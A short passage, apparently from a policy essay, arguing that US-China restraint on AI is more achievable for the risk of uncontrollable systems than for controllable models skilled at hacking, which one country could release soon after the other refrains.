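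The reply is therefore stronger for some dangers than for others. Neither government gains from a system that nobody can control, so China could plausibly match American limits on that risk. But a government can use a controllable model that is very good at hacking to attack others. If only the United States restrained such models, the protection might last just a few months, until a Chinese company published an equivalent.
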